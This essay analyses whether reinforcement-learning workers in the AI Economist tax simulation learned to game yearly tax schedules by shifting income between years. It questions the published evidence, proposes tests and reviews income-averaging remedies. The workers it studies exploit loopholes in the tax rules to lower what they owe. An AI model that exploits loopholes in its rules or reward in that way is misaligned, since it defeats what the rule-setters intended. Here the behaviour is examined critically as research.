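Learning from experience requires working out which actions led to which rewards. This credit assignment problem is hard here because a builder may buy wood in one year, use it in the next and pay the tax at the end of that year.

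The workers learn through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The expectation comes from a second learned function, the value function V, which estimates the discounted reward still to come from a given situation. At each step, the prediction error is

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward and sₜ the worker's situation. The error is positive if the reward, together with the new estimate, is higher than the old estimate. The method then scores an action by adding up the errors that follow it, with weights that shrink over time:

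Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

Aₜ is called the advantage. In both versions λ is 0.98, so γλ is about 0.978. The weight falls to 50 percent after 31 steps, 37 percent after 45 and 11 percent after 100. The number of steps to 37 percent is a common measure of how far such a sum extends.

Suppose a builder buys wood halfway through one year and pays tax on the finished house at the end of the next, 150 steps later. An unexpectedly low tax bill has a weight of less than 4 percent in the purchase's score, although discounting alone would give it 74 percent. The value function has to make up the difference.

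It can do this by learning that some situations tend to lead to high rewards. At first, it might learn that a builder with a large stock and a low marginal rate is about to earn a lot. Later, it can learn that a large stock is valuable at the start of the year, and then at the end of the year before. Once V rises with the stock, buying wood at a good price immediately produces a positive error, so the method no longer has to wait for the tax bill.

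The worker also needs the value function within a single year, because building a house raises utility at once, while the tax lowers it only at the end of the year. If V didn't anticipate the tax, a house built early in the year would look almost untaxed. The inputs for the marginal rate and the time elapsed in the year make the tax easier to predict.

Training collects experience in batches of 200 steps, exactly two tax years, from each of 30 copies of the simulation (60 in 2020). Each episode starts with a new batch, so the first two years fall in one batch, the next two in another, and so on. When a worker moves income from the first year to the second, both years are in the same batch. When it moves income from the second to the third, the batch ends before the payoff, and the method has to rely on V for everything afterwards.

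### Uneven income without a plan

A worker could also end up with uneven income without learning to plan across years. Under a regressive schedule, a worker that has already earned a lot in a year has more reason to keep working than one that has earned little.

The builder in the earlier example earns 20 coins per house and pays 5 for materials. Each house takes 2.41 units of labour, counting one move, two purchases and the building itself. In an economy of four workers, the builder gets back a quarter of its own tax through the rebate. At a marginal rate of 60 percent, another house is worth the labour only if the builder holds less than about 210 coins. At 20 percent, that limit rises to about 1,400 coins.

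If this builder has 500 coins, the coin from building ten houses in a year would add 22.9 to its utility, but the labour would subtract 24.1. For twenty-five houses, the coin would add 65.4 and the labour would subtract 60.3. The builder therefore does best to build either many houses or none. In a year when wood and stone are scarce, it does best to stop early, and the leftover materials make the next year more productive. Its income would then alternate somewhat between high and low years even if it considered only the current year.

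This simpler rule depends much less on the value function, because near the end of a year the tax bill is within the 45 steps that the advantage covers well. It would also lower the worker's total tax compared with even income. One could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether builders in low-income years buy extra materials too late to use them before the year ends. A builder following the simpler rule would have no reason to do so.

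## What the experiments measured

Both papers measure tax gaming in the same way. Zheng and colleagues added up the tax that a worker owed over the ten tax years of an episode, then worked out what it would have owed had it earned its average income in every year. This hypothetical amount is the smoothed-income benchmark. The saving is the difference between the two:

saving = Σₜ Tₜ(z̄) − Σₜ Tₜ(zₜ)

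where zₜ is the worker's income in year t, z̄ is its average yearly income, and Tₜ is the tax schedule in year t. If the saving is positive, the worker paid less tax on its uneven income than it would have paid on an even one.

### The two published results

In their 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues charted a single episode under the learned planner, after its tax policy had settled. One chart shows the yearly income of the most skilled worker, which varied considerably around its average. Another compares the worker's ten tax bills with the ten it would have received if it had earned that average every year, and the actual total is lower. They write that workers behaved this way under both the Saez formula and the learned planner, but they don't say how often, or why they picked this episode.

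The 2022 paper has more data, all from the four-worker economy on the Open-Quadrant map. Zheng and colleagues again charted one episode, and then the savings in every episode they analysed. They repeated the training ten times under each regime, with different random numbers, and used the last 40 episodes of each run, for a total of 400 episodes, 4,000 tax years and 16,000 yearly incomes per regime. They attribute the gaming to high-income workers and report seeing none under the progressive US-style schedule.

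The 400 episodes come from only ten training runs. According to Zheng and colleagues' description of the raw data, the 40 episodes from each run are the last ten from each of four copies of the simulation, so they all come from nearly identical networks. If the workers in one run learned to alternate between high and low incomes, most of its 40 episodes would probably show it. The sample size for judging how reliably training produces gaming is therefore ten. The error bars in this part of the paper show the spread across episodes, not across runs.

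Both papers show the size of the tax savings only in charts. Readers can calculate exact numbers from the raw data, which Zheng and colleagues published in December 2021 along with the code that draws the charts.

### The high rate above 510 coins

In the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues attribute the gaming to "lower top tax rates" under the Saez formula and the learned planner. However, the learned planner's rate on income above 510 coins was higher than the Saez formula's or the US-style schedule's.

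The low rates between 160 and 510 coins probably caused the gaming. Ignoring the cost of materials, the best builder's income from its ninth to 22nd houses of the year fell entirely within this range, so it could use the low rates in its good years and stop before reaching the high rate. In the 2022 version, too, few incomes under the learned planner reached the top bracket.

This explanation relies on average rates. The 2020 paper doesn't show how much the rates varied around those averages, so the rates in the charted episode may have been different.

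### Accidental savings

A worker can have a positive saving without having responded to the tax at all. To see why, suppose that the schedule stays the same for the whole episode and that the worker's income is never negative. The saving then splits into one term for each bracket cut-off b:

saving = Σ_b (drop in the marginal rate at b) · E(b)

E(b) = Σₜ max(zₜ − b, 0) − 10 · max(z̄ − b, 0)

E(b) is the extra income that the worker earned above the cut-off because its income was uneven. It depends only on the incomes and, by Jensen's inequality, is never negative. The drop in the rate depends only on the schedule, and a rise counts as a negative drop. Under the US-style schedule every drop is negative, so the saving can't be positive, whatever the workers do. Under a regressive schedule the saving can't be negative.

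In a hypothetical example, a builder has yearly incomes of 100, 300, 220, 60, 260, 180, 340, 140, 240 and 160 coins, an average of 200. These incomes differ only because of its luck in finding wood and stone, and would be the same under any tax. The table applies five tax schedules to them, including two invented ones from the discussion of concave schedules and the convex envelope.

| Tax schedule | Actual tax | Tax on even income | Saving |
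| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat rate of 25% | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| US-style | 478.5 | 453.2 | −25.3 |
| 60% up to 100 coins, 20% above | 784 | 800 | 16 |
| 10% up to 40, 50% up to 160, 10% up to 440, 60% above | 608 | 680 | 72 |

In the last row, the builder's yearly incomes exceeded the 160-coin cut-off by a total of 580 coins over the ten years. If the builder had earned the same total evenly, the excess would have been 400 coins. The tax rate drops by 40 percentage points at that cut-off, so the extra 180 coins save 72 coins in tax. The other cut-offs don't affect the saving, because all ten incomes lie between 40 and 440 coins.

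By this measure, the builder games the last two schedules and loses money under the US-style one, although it never reacted to any of them. The published results differ between the regimes in the same way. If Zheng and colleagues used this measure to conclude that workers did not game the US-style schedule, they would have reached that conclusion however the workers behaved. This difference confirms that the schedules have the expected shapes, but it is weak evidence that workers vary their income because of tax.

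In Gather-Trade-Build, a worker's income can vary between years for reasons unrelated to tax. Wood and stone reappear at random. Each worker samples its actions from a probability distribution, and training includes a bonus that keeps those actions somewhat random. Income may also rise or fall over the ten years because a worker starts the episode without coin or materials and gains less utility from each further coin as it gets richer. Under a constant tax schedule, the order of the years doesn't affect the total tax, so a steady decline in income has the same effect as alternating between the same high and low incomes.

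Zheng and colleagues' 2020 paper has an example of such a change without any tax. In one free-market episode, the second most skilled worker built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling materials.

The size of the saving would help to show whether a worker shifted its income by strategy or by luck. Under the last schedule in the table, a worker that earns 2,000 coins over ten years pays the least tax by earning 440 coins in each of four years and 40 in each of the other six. The total tax is then 392 coins, 288 less than on even income. The builder whose income varied by luck saved 72 coins, a quarter of that maximum. A worker would be unlikely to save close to 288 coins by accident. Savings as a share of the maximum would therefore be more informative than savings in coins, but neither paper's text gives either figure.

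Zheng and colleagues summarize a supplementary chart in the 2022 paper, which relates gaming to other quantities, as showing that gaming tends to increase with tax revenue across all tax policies. This doesn't settle why incomes vary, because when workers earn more, they owe more tax, and the same percentage variation in their incomes shifts more coins between brackets.

### How to test whether workers respond to tax

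A direct test would compare how much workers' incomes vary from year to year under each regime, without using their tax bills. If workers respond to the shape of the schedule, their incomes should vary more under the Saez formula than without tax, and less under the US-style schedule, which penalizes variation. If the variation is accidental, there is no reason to expect this order. Because taxes also change workers' total earnings, the comparison should use the standard deviation of each worker's yearly income divided by its average.

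Comparing gatherers with builders provides another check. A gatherer that can't earn enough in one year to reach the lower tax rates has little reason to make its income uneven, so any extra variation under the learned planner should appear mainly among the builders. If gatherers' incomes become just as uneven, the cause is more likely to be something that affects everyone, such as an unstable market for materials.

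Neither paper's main text compares how much income varies under the different regimes. Such comparisons would not require training new workers, because the public data from Zheng and colleagues contain 40 detailed episode logs for each run under all four regimes, on all six combinations of map and starting positions.

The Split-World maps would be useful too, because the learned planner's schedule depended on where the best builders lived. When it was trained on equality times productivity and the two best builders had access to both wood and stone, it taxed incomes between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When those builders lived in the half without wood, it taxed the higher range at higher rates. Workers that respond to the schedule should have incomes that are more uneven from year to year when the higher range is taxed less. Access to materials also affects income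 directly, but the runs without tax on the same maps show how much variation that causes on its own.

#### Responses to announced rates

Another test uses the changes in tax rates between years. When the schedule changes, part of the saving comes from earning more in years with lower rates. To isolate this part, one can average an episode's ten yearly schedules, calculate the tax on the worker's actual incomes under the average schedule, and subtract the tax it owed. If its incomes are unrelated to the rates, the difference is zero on average. A consistently positive difference would be much better evidence that the worker responds to the rates than the total saving is.

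This result could still mislead, because the planner also responds to the workers. It might lower the rates when a builder has a large stock and is about to earn a lot anyway. However, the planner samples its rates from a probability distribution, so the rates can differ between two years even when its observations are the same. Comparing incomes between such years would largely avoid the problem. A cleaner experiment would stop all training and set the rates by hand. For example, it could impose a high rate on incomes above 160 coins every other year and test whether builders move their work to the lower-rate years.

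The existing data probably can't provide this kind of evidence for the Saez formula. In the 2020 version, one tax year across all 60 copies of the simulation added only 240 incomes to the 30,000 used to estimate the elasticity, so the estimate can't have changed much within an episode. If the rest of the formula was equally stable, nearly all of the tax saving came from the shape of the schedule, which also lowers tax when income varies by accident.

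#### Retraining under a flat tax

Workers could also be varying their income because taxes in general make work less rewarding. Training them under a flat tax that raises about as much revenue as the Saez formula would test this, because a flat tax also discourages work, but varying their income doesn't lower the tax they owe. If incomes are clearly more uneven under the Saez formula, the shape of its schedule is the most likely reason.

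Zheng and colleagues trained workers under a range of flat taxes, but used these runs only to estimate the elasticity for the Saez formula. Their preprint reports total income from the runs but no measure of gaming. Their public data include the trained networks, though the description lists no episode logs for them. Someone would have to rerun the networks to get the yearly incomes, which takes far less computing than training them.

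Some of the variation in income is probably a response to tax, given what the workers observe and what training rewards. But this is an inference from the simulation's design, and the published savings would also fit incomes that varied by chance. Even clear evidence of a response wouldn't show that workers plan across years, since they could follow the simpler rule of building many houses or none without considering other years.

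### What the benchmark holds fixed

The smoothed-income benchmark keeps the worker's total income and each year's tax rates unchanged. But a worker with even income would probably have earned a different total, because alternating between high- and low-income years changes the effective tax rate on additional income. That worker might also run short of wood and stone in some years, and buying them more regularly would change their prices.

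If gaming were impossible, the planner's rates would change too, since it observes the previous year's incomes, so the saving does not equal the revenue lost to gaming. The smaller rebate and any delay in income also make the worker's own gain smaller than the saving.

### Replications and later studies

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the gaming result, although the code has been public for years. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), which builds on the same simulation, mentions the gaming in an appendix that describes the original work.

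A replication should now take less computing power. *EconGym* (2025), which introduces a set of economic simulations for testing AI, lists a faster tax simulation called EconoJax that can hold 100 workers, compared with ten in the AI Economist. With 100 workers, a worker that saves a coin in tax would lose only a hundredth of it through the rebate, so it would gain slightly more from gaming the tax.

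Varying the workers' preferences would also be useful. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes tax policies trained in a similar economy. Policies from ordinary reinforcement learning did well with the kind of workers they were trained on, but poorly when the workers valued coin differently or acted more randomly. The savings from shifting income could be just as sensitive to these differences. Workers who act more randomly would have more uneven incomes by accident, so they might save more under a regressive schedule despite being worse at planning.

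Researchers could also look for gaming in the 2020 experiment with people. Zheng and colleagues ran 125 games, each with ten tax years, and dropped 14 in which total income was below 1,000 coins. Participants played under fixed tax schedules, including the average Saez rates and a learned schedule with high rates in the middle brackets. Gathering had no labour cost in this version, so a participant could collect materials in one year and build with them in the next, losing only time.

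The screen told participants how many more houses would be profitable in the current tax year. This helped them understand the game, but it may have led them to treat each year separately. Zheng and colleagues report equality, productivity and social welfare for these games, but not how much each participant's income varied from one tax year to the next.

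## How the tax-setting planner responds

The learned planner trains on the incomes workers earn, including any income they have shifted between years. Tax gaming therefore influences the rates the planner sets, and those rates also cause tax gaming.

### Leader and followers

Economists call this kind of problem a Stackelberg game. One party, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the followers observe it before choosing their own. The leader's best strategy depends on how the followers will react, as *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) explains. Here the planner leads by announcing a tax schedule, and the workers follow. In symbols, the planner looks for the rates τ that maximize

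W(τ, b(τ))

where W is social welfare and b(τ) is what the workers do once they have adapted to τ.

When workers shift income between years, they can change which of two tax schedules raises more revenue. Suppose a builder earns an average of 100 coins a year. A flat tax of 45 percent raises 45 coins a year however the builder times its income. A tax of 60 percent on the first 100 coins and 20 percent on the rest raises 60 coins a year if the builder earns 100 coins every year, but only 40 if it alternates between 0 and 200. A planner that assumed steady incomes would overestimate the revenue from the second schedule by 50 percent.

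Revenue isn't the planner's goal, though, because all of it goes back to the workers. One of its two goals is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total coin that the workers hold. Equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, so it is 1 if everyone holds the same amount and 0 if one worker holds everything. For four workers, ranked from the poorest (C₁) to the richest (C₄), the product simplifies to

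2 · C₁ + (4/3) · C₂ + (2/3) · C₃ + 0 · C₄

The richest worker's coins have no weight in the planner's objective. If that worker pays one coin less in tax, the other three each lose a quarter of a coin in rebates, and the objective falls by exactly one coin.

The planner still has a reason to keep the richest worker building, because the worker's purchases and taxes benefit the others. Suppose a builder pays the poorest worker 2 coins for wood and the second poorest 3 coins for stone, then makes a profit of 15 coins on the house. The purchases add 8 to the planner's objective, and a 20 percent tax on the profit adds 3, ignoring the tax on the gatherers' own income. If low rates lead the builder to build four extra houses, the objective rises by 44, which outweighs the 40 coins of tax the builder avoids by shifting income between years. A tax schedule that workers can game may therefore still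 be the better one.

The planner's other goal is a weighted sum of utilities, which the researchers call utilitarian. It gives the builder's coin some weight, but unlike equality times productivity, it also subtracts for the builder's labour.

### Both sides learn at once

A textbook leader would judge each tax schedule by what workers do after fully adapting to it, which would mean retraining the workers for every schedule. In the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues instead update the planner's and workers' networks together, from the same episodes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this method as nested reinforcement learning, but Zheng and colleagues stressed in 2020 that the training itself is not nested.

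The workers' network learns faster than the planner's. In the settings that Zheng and colleagues list for the 2022 version, the workers' network gets 40 updates per batch, while the planner's gets four, with a learning rate a third as high. The workers' network also has far more data, because a batch with four workers contains 24,000 worker actions but only 60 choices of tax schedule.

The planner's updates capture only part of the workers' response. The workers' network takes the tax rates as inputs, so their actions can change as soon as the rates do. Further training also changes the network itself, but this takes many batches. If the planner tries a flat tax for a year after the workers have learned to alternate under a stable schedule, they may keep alternating for a while, so the trial doesn't show how they would work after retraining.

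The planner also has a credit assignment problem. It sets the tax rates on the first step of the year, but redistribution happens on the last. With the same discounting of prediction errors as for the workers, the result of redistribution has a weight of only about 11 percent in the schedule's score.

In a similar tax game, the planner did much better when workers had more time to adapt to each change in rates. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to play both the planner and up to 100 workers, who chose their working hours. The planner reached 62 percent of the best achievable welfare when it changed the rates every 8 steps, 85 percent when it changed them every 64 steps, and 90 percent when it changed them every 128 steps. Doubling the interval again brought no improvement, because the workers had finished adjusting within about 120 steps.

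### Welfare under the learned planner

The learned planner achieved higher welfare than the Saez formula in every version of Gather-Trade-Build. The table lists the gains on the four-quadrant map reported in the 2020 and 2022 papers.

| Economy | Equality times productivity | Utilitarian welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020, four workers | 16% | not a training goal |
| 2022, four workers | over 12% | over 8% |
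| 2022, ten workers | over 8.6% | over 2% |

In the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues also compared the learned planner with the free market. Equality was 47 percent higher under the planner, and productivity was 11 percent lower. The later gains over the Saez formula are smaller, but the formula was a stronger baseline in 2022 because its elasticity was better chosen.

By the researchers' measure, workers gamed both the Saez formula and the learned planner, so these percentages, which compare the two, don't show how much gaming worsened either one's results. The US-style schedule, which workers can't game, often beat the Saez formula on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. Gaming might be part of the reason, but the two schedules also take different amounts at each income level.

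The planner's advantage shrank in the 2020 games with people. A fixed version of its schedule only matched the Saez rates on equality multiplied by productivity, although it did better on a measure that gives poorer participants more weight. Participants couldn't trade, so low tax rates for builders couldn't help gatherers by raising demand for their materials. Participants also blocked each other's paths, and productivity varied a lot between games.

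### Revenue and gaming

In the supplementary chart, gaming tends to rise with revenue. Zheng and colleagues report that the learned planner loses more revenue as gaming increases, but still collects more than the other tax policies after those losses. It also has the highest volume of trade, which goes along with higher revenue, higher average income and more equality.

These correlations don't show that gaming raises revenue, or that the planner accepts gaming in return for revenue. Higher rates on middle incomes could increase both revenue and measured gaming, even if no worker changed its behaviour. For example, the builder in the previous section had yearly incomes that varied by luck between 60 and 340 coins. Under the schedule with a 50 percent rate from 40 to 160 coins and 10 percent from there to 440, it paid 608 coins over ten years and saved 72 compared with a steady income. With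 a middle rate of 30 percent, it would have paid 404 coins on the same incomes and saved 36. The higher middle rate increases revenue because it takes more from the builder, and it increases measured gaming because it makes the drop in the rate at 160 coins larger.

### The learned schedule

In the four-worker economy, the learned planner's high tax rates from 39 to 160 coins rose further above its low rates on either side during training. Zheng and colleagues found that between 250 million and a billion steps, the planner raised its rates in that range and on the first 9 coins, while keeping the others low.

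They consider the economy too complex for an intuitive explanation of these schedules, but standard tax theory suggests a partial one. If the rate is 50 percent between 39.475 and 160.725 coins, any worker that earns more than this pays about 60.6 coins on the income in that bracket. For a builder with an income of 300 coins, this works like a fixed charge, because the amount stays the same if it builds another house. The low rate above 160 coins then lets it keep most of the pay for that house. The high middle rate mainly discourages workers whose income falls in that bracket.

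The results fit this explanation. Incomes between 204 and 510 coins were at least 64 percent more common than under the other regimes, while incomes above 510 were much rarer. The best builder transferred 46 percent more to the other workers through taxes and rebates, and the low-skilled workers earned 9 percent more from trading.

The charge raises money from a builder without discouraging further work, but the builder can avoid it by skipping a year, which makes it worthwhile to shift income between years.

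### Why the planner leaves the gap

The planner could have set the same rate in every bracket, which would have removed the gain from alternating. It may have kept different rates because of limits on the taxes it can set, because its training was incomplete, or because the low rates add more to welfare than gaming takes away.

The planner can tax only the current year's income, using fixed cut-offs and one schedule for everyone, so it can't combine its schedule with a tax on several years' income. These limits don't explain why it chose falling rates above 160 coins, because they also allowed a flat tax.

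The planner isn't allowed to set personal tax rates, but in the four-worker economy the rate on income from 204 to 510 coins is in effect a personal one, because only the best builder earns enough to reach that bracket. The planner observes each worker's holdings, so it could raise this rate whenever the builder starts a year with a large stock of materials. A builder that learned to expect this would have less reason to stock up. Researchers could check whether the planner does this by using the episode logs that Zheng and colleagues published, but not from average rates.

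The gap is not an accident of individual runs. Zheng and colleagues compared the tax schedules from pairs of runs and found a median distance of 0.15 within the same setting and 0.57 between different settings. If spread evenly over the seven brackets, these distances would be about 6 and 22 percentage points per bracket. The gap also doesn't look like a leftover from early training, since the rates below it rose as training went on.

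All the runs used the same training method, however, so they could all have settled on the same suboptimal schedule. Finding a better one might require changing several rates at once and then waiting for the workers to adapt. The planner nearly matched the Saez formula in the one-step economy, but workers there can't move income between years, so that result doesn't rule this out.

Training the workers better wouldn't close the gap, because they would only get better at using it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* illustrates this with traffic that can take either of two links, one of which gets slower as it fills. The average travel time is lowest, at 0.75, when half the traffic takes each link. But the link that slows down is still faster for each traveller until it is full, so everyone takes it and the average rises to 1. A toll can fix this, whereas travellers with a better learning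 algorithm would still all choose that link.

The figures for trade and revenue are consistent with the benefits of the low rates outweighing the harm from gaming. But they compare the learned schedule only with the other three regimes, not with a version of itself without the low rates. A direct test would raise the rates on incomes between 160 and 510 coins to the level of the middle brackets, retrain the workers and measure welfare again. The low rates would be worth keeping if welfare fell, while a rise would mean that the planner's training had stopped short of the best schedule.

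A check that takes less work could use the flat-tax runs, whose training histories Zheng and colleagues also published. If the best flat tax gave higher welfare than the learned planner, the planner must have missed a better available schedule. Otherwise, it might still have missed a better one of another shape. The evidence so far shows that neither the limits alone nor chance differences between runs can explain the gap, but it isn't enough to tell whether the gap is worthwhile or the result of a training failure shared across runs.

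### How gaming feeds into the Saez formula

The Saez formula has no network to train, but its rates also respond to gaming. It treats each worker's income in each tax year as a separate data point, so a builder with uneven income looks like several people in different brackets.

Suppose the best builder earns 560 coins every year and nobody else reaches the top bracket, which starts at about 510. With an elasticity of 1 and no weight on top earners in the government's goal, a is 560 / (560 − 510), or 11.2, and the formula gives a top rate of 8 percent. If the builder instead alternates between 460 and 660 coins, only its high-income years count towards the top bracket. The average income in that bracket rises to 660, a falls to 4.4 and the rate rises to 19 percent. In this example the formula discourages gaming, because the higher top rate makes high-income years less attractive. If the builder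 then evened out its income, the rate would fall again.

Shifting income between years also affects the welfare weights, which are inversely proportional to income. A builder that earns 5 coins in a year of stocking up gets 60 times the weight of one that earns 300. The formula treats the low-earning builder the same as a worker that is always poor. More of these low-income years reduce the relative weight of high incomes, which raises the tax rates on high incomes if nothing else changes.

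In the 2020 version, the elasticity was also part of this loop, because Zheng and colleagues re-estimated it at the start of every tax year from recent incomes and tax rates. Suppose a builder's income alternates between 80 and 320 coins, under a tax of 60 percent up to 100 coins and 20 percent above. The builder keeps 40 percent of the next coin in low years and 80 percent in high years. Its income quadruples when that share doubles, which looks like an elasticity of 2, yet it might earn the same total under any flat tax. Even random variation in income would create this pattern, because low incomes face higher marginal rates under a regressive schedule. The higher estimate then lowers the tax rates that the formula produces.

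This loop is slow relative to a single episode but fast relative to all of training. The 30,000 incomes used in 2020 cover about 12 episodes from each of the 60 copies of the simulation, and each copy ran for more than 6,000 episodes after the taxes began. Zheng and colleagues don't report how much gaming changed the Saez rates.

### Two values for the elasticity

In the 2022 paper, the elasticity estimated from flat taxes was about 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best with a value of about 3 on both welfare measures. The researchers tried each value in three training runs. If a is 2 and top earners have no weight, the formula gives a top rate of 36 percent with an elasticity of 0.87 and 14 percent with an elasticity of 3.

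Zheng and colleagues call interactions between workers, such as trade, a key factor in this mismatch. The Saez formula leaves out what gatherers lose when a builder facing a higher tax rate buys less from them. Using a higher elasticity lowers the builder's rate, which can partly make up for the omission. This explanation is plausible, but the flat-tax estimate already includes some of the interaction because it uses the total income of all four workers. It doesn't account for the loss falling on poorer workers, whose income counts for more in both welfare measures.

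Timing may be another factor, although this is an inference the researchers did not test. Workers gain nothing from shifting income between years under a flat tax, so the flat-tax runs don't measure how strongly they do so when rates differ between brackets. Under the Saez formula, a higher rate in one bracket may cause workers to move income out of that bracket and into another year. Taxable income in that bracket would then fall by more than an elasticity of 0.87 predicts, even if the workers' total income stayed the same.

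The elasticity of 3 is the setting at which the formula performs best, not a direct measurement of behaviour, so it can compensate for any error in the formula, including welfare weights that don't match the planner's goal. Treating the whole episode as a single tax year, with cut-offs ten times as high, would help separate timing from trade. Workers could still trade but would have no other year to move income to. If the best elasticity stayed near 3, timing would not be needed to explain the mismatch.

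### Later work on strategic followers

In much of the later research on learned planners, followers either have no reason to shift income over time or can't plan ahead. In the tax game by Karten and colleagues, each step's utility depends only on that step's income, tax and labour, so under a constant schedule the same working hours are best at every step and alternating brings no advantage. Their planner came within 10 to 35 percent of the welfare under a Saez schedule, but it was not tested against followers who shift income between steps. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* assumes that followers respond only to the current round.

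*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) drops this assumption and studies one leader with one fully strategic follower, which may accept a worse result now to mislead the leader and do better later. A well-known result about pricing suggests that the leader can't learn effectively in this case. The paper shows that, on average over possible followers, the leader can still do better by learning. This is encouraging for a tax planner, but it doesn't cover several workers that also trade with each other.

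A planner might respond better to gaming if it could identify what kind of taxpayer earned each income. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), the planner infers agent traits that it can't observe directly. A tax planner that inferred skill this way could distinguish a builder in a low-income year from a gatherer, although it would still have to apply the same tax schedule to both.

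Other projects have simulated larger economies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a planner that learns against a whole population, modeled as a distribution of people's situations and actions. In a simulator called TaxAI, the planner achieved a fourfold gain in GDP per person over the Saez formula and a nineteenfold gain over the 2022 US tax schedule. Gains of that size probably depend heavily on how the simulator works, and they don't show whether individual households shifted income between years.

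*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds competition between governments. Each government sets taxes for its own households, and capital flows towards governments with lower capital taxes. With two governments, the paper's training method gave 4.1 percent higher GDP than a standard method that trains each agent independently, and it lowered inequality of income and wealth by about 5 percent. But the capital moves by a fixed formula, in proportion to the gap between a government's tax rate and the average, so the governments learn to respond to a form of tax avoidance that the households never have to learn.

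## Tax rules that remove the gain from timing

The planner cannot change some of the rules in Gather-Trade-Build. The simulation taxes each year separately, counts only coin as income, and allows new rates every year. Changing these rules could remove the gain from uneven income whatever rates the planner chose, but every change has drawbacks, and most would still leave some way to save tax.

### Income averaging

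The most direct remedy is to tax a worker on its average income. In the two-year example, the rate is 60 percent on the first 100 coins and 20 percent on income above that. A worker that earns nothing in the first year and 200 coins in the second has an average income of 100 coins, so it owes 60 coins for each year, or 120 in total. A worker that earns 100 coins each year also owes 120, so shifting income between years no longer lowers the tax.

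The hard part of averaging income is collecting tax before anyone knows the average. From 1928 to 1932, Wisconsin taxed people on their average income over the last three years. The state ended this during the Depression, when people objected to paying tax in lean years on income from better ones. It also had trouble collecting from people who moved away. A rolling average would have similar problems in the simulation. With a two-year window, half the income from the last year of an episode would escape tax. Workers could also switch to slower cycles. If a worker repeatedly earned nothing for two years and then 200 coins a year for two years, a two-year average would recover only half of the tax the worker saves.

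Vickrey (1939), in *Averaging of Income for Income-Tax Purposes*, proposed cumulative averaging to avoid these problems. Each year, the tax authority works out the tax on all income since the start of the averaging period as if it had arrived evenly, and subtracts the tax already paid. Leaving out interest, and with the same schedule every year, the tax due in year t is

t · T(Sₜ / t) − (tax paid in earlier years)

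where Sₜ is the worker's total income so far. After ten years the worker has paid 10 · T(z̄), so the smoothed-income benchmark becomes its actual tax bill. If the rates change, Vickrey applies each year's rates to the average income. With a flat rate of 50 percent one year and 30 percent the next, a worker with 200 coins then owes 80 in total, whichever year it earns them in.

Vickrey also credits interest on tax already paid, so paying late brings no advantage. In his example, a taxpayer has net income of $9,200 in 1937 and $18,500 in 1938. The $252 paid for 1937 is worth $264.60 a year later at 5 percent. The $12.60 of interest counts as income too, because someone who had postponed the tax could have invested the money. A two-year table gives a tax of $1,204.02 on the total, and subtracting $264.60 leaves $939.42 to pay. Taxing 1938 separately at the same rates would have cost $1,065.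 Coin earns no interest in Gather-Trade-Build, but the workers' discounting also favors paying late, and the credit would have to grow by about 22 percent a year to offset it.

Under averaging, a worker with an average income of 150 coins would pay more tax in total but keep 80 percent of any further income, instead of the 60 percent it keeps by alternating. The planner's combination of high middle rates and low upper rates would then affect a builder the same way it affects a steady earner.

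Vickrey proved that under stable rates that rise with income, a taxpayer never pays more in a below-average year than under separate yearly taxation. The result reverses when rates fall with income. For example, a worker that earns 200 coins in the first year pays 80, then owes another 40 in a year without income. The worker can still pay in this simulation because the tax never exceeds its total income, which is the coin it would hold before taxes and rebates. People who have already spent their money might be unable to pay.

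Drèze (2024) recalls that when Vickrey won the 1996 economics prize for later work, he drew attention to cumulative averaging instead.

### Averaging in the United States

Under a progressive schedule, averaging helps people with uneven incomes but hurts the workers that game the tax. Governments can therefore make averaging optional and expect people with uneven incomes to choose it. A rule against tax gaming would have to be compulsory, because the workers it targets would not choose it.

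The US Congress introduced general averaging in 1964 and widened it in 1969. From then on, a taxpayer could average the part of a year's income that exceeded 120 percent of their average income over the previous four years. The tax on that part was five times the extra tax due on one fifth of it. In Schmalbeck's example, someone earns $3,000, $4,000, $6,000, $7,000 and $30,000 in successive years, and the tax rate is 10 percent up to $10,000 and 20 percent above. The total tax is $7,000 without averaging, $5,400 with it, and $5,000 if the same total income is spread evenly over the five years. The rule gave no relief in a year when income fell.

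The use of income averaging grew from 246,000 tax returns in 1964 to 2.7 million in 1974 and over 6.5 million in 1981, when it saved taxpayers nearly $4 billion. Many of the taxpayers who used it didn't have fluctuating incomes. Steuerle, McHugh and Sunley (1977), in *Income Averaging*, followed a sample of taxpayers from 1967 to 1971 and found that 34 percent of those who averaged did so again the next year. Their incomes were mostly growing steadily. Only 31 percent of the eligible taxpayers in the sample used the rule in 1971, and those who didn't had much less to gain on average.

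Schmalbeck argued in 1984 that averaging improved fairness too little to justify the lost revenue. The president's 1985 tax proposals (U.S. Treasury Department, 1985) listed repeal of averaging among the measures to reduce recordkeeping and complexity. Congress ended general averaging in the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which also weakened the case for it by making rates flatter. Lehman and Phelps, in *Tax Reform Act of 1986*, describe two main rates of 15 and 28 percent, with a 33 percent band for some upper-middle incomes. Above that band the rate fell back to 28 percent, which created a downward kink.

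Farmers' incomes depend on harvests and prices, and the Congressional Research Service's *Income Tax Averaging* (1988) examined the argument that they paid too much tax without averaging. Congress restored averaging for farmers in 1997 and extended it to commercial fishing in 2004. Under the *Internal Revenue Code*, farmers and fishers can choose an amount of this year's farming or fishing income, add a third of it to their income for each of the three previous years, and pay the extra tax they would have owed for those years. Utah State University Extension (2025) describes this as filling brackets left unused in earlier years.

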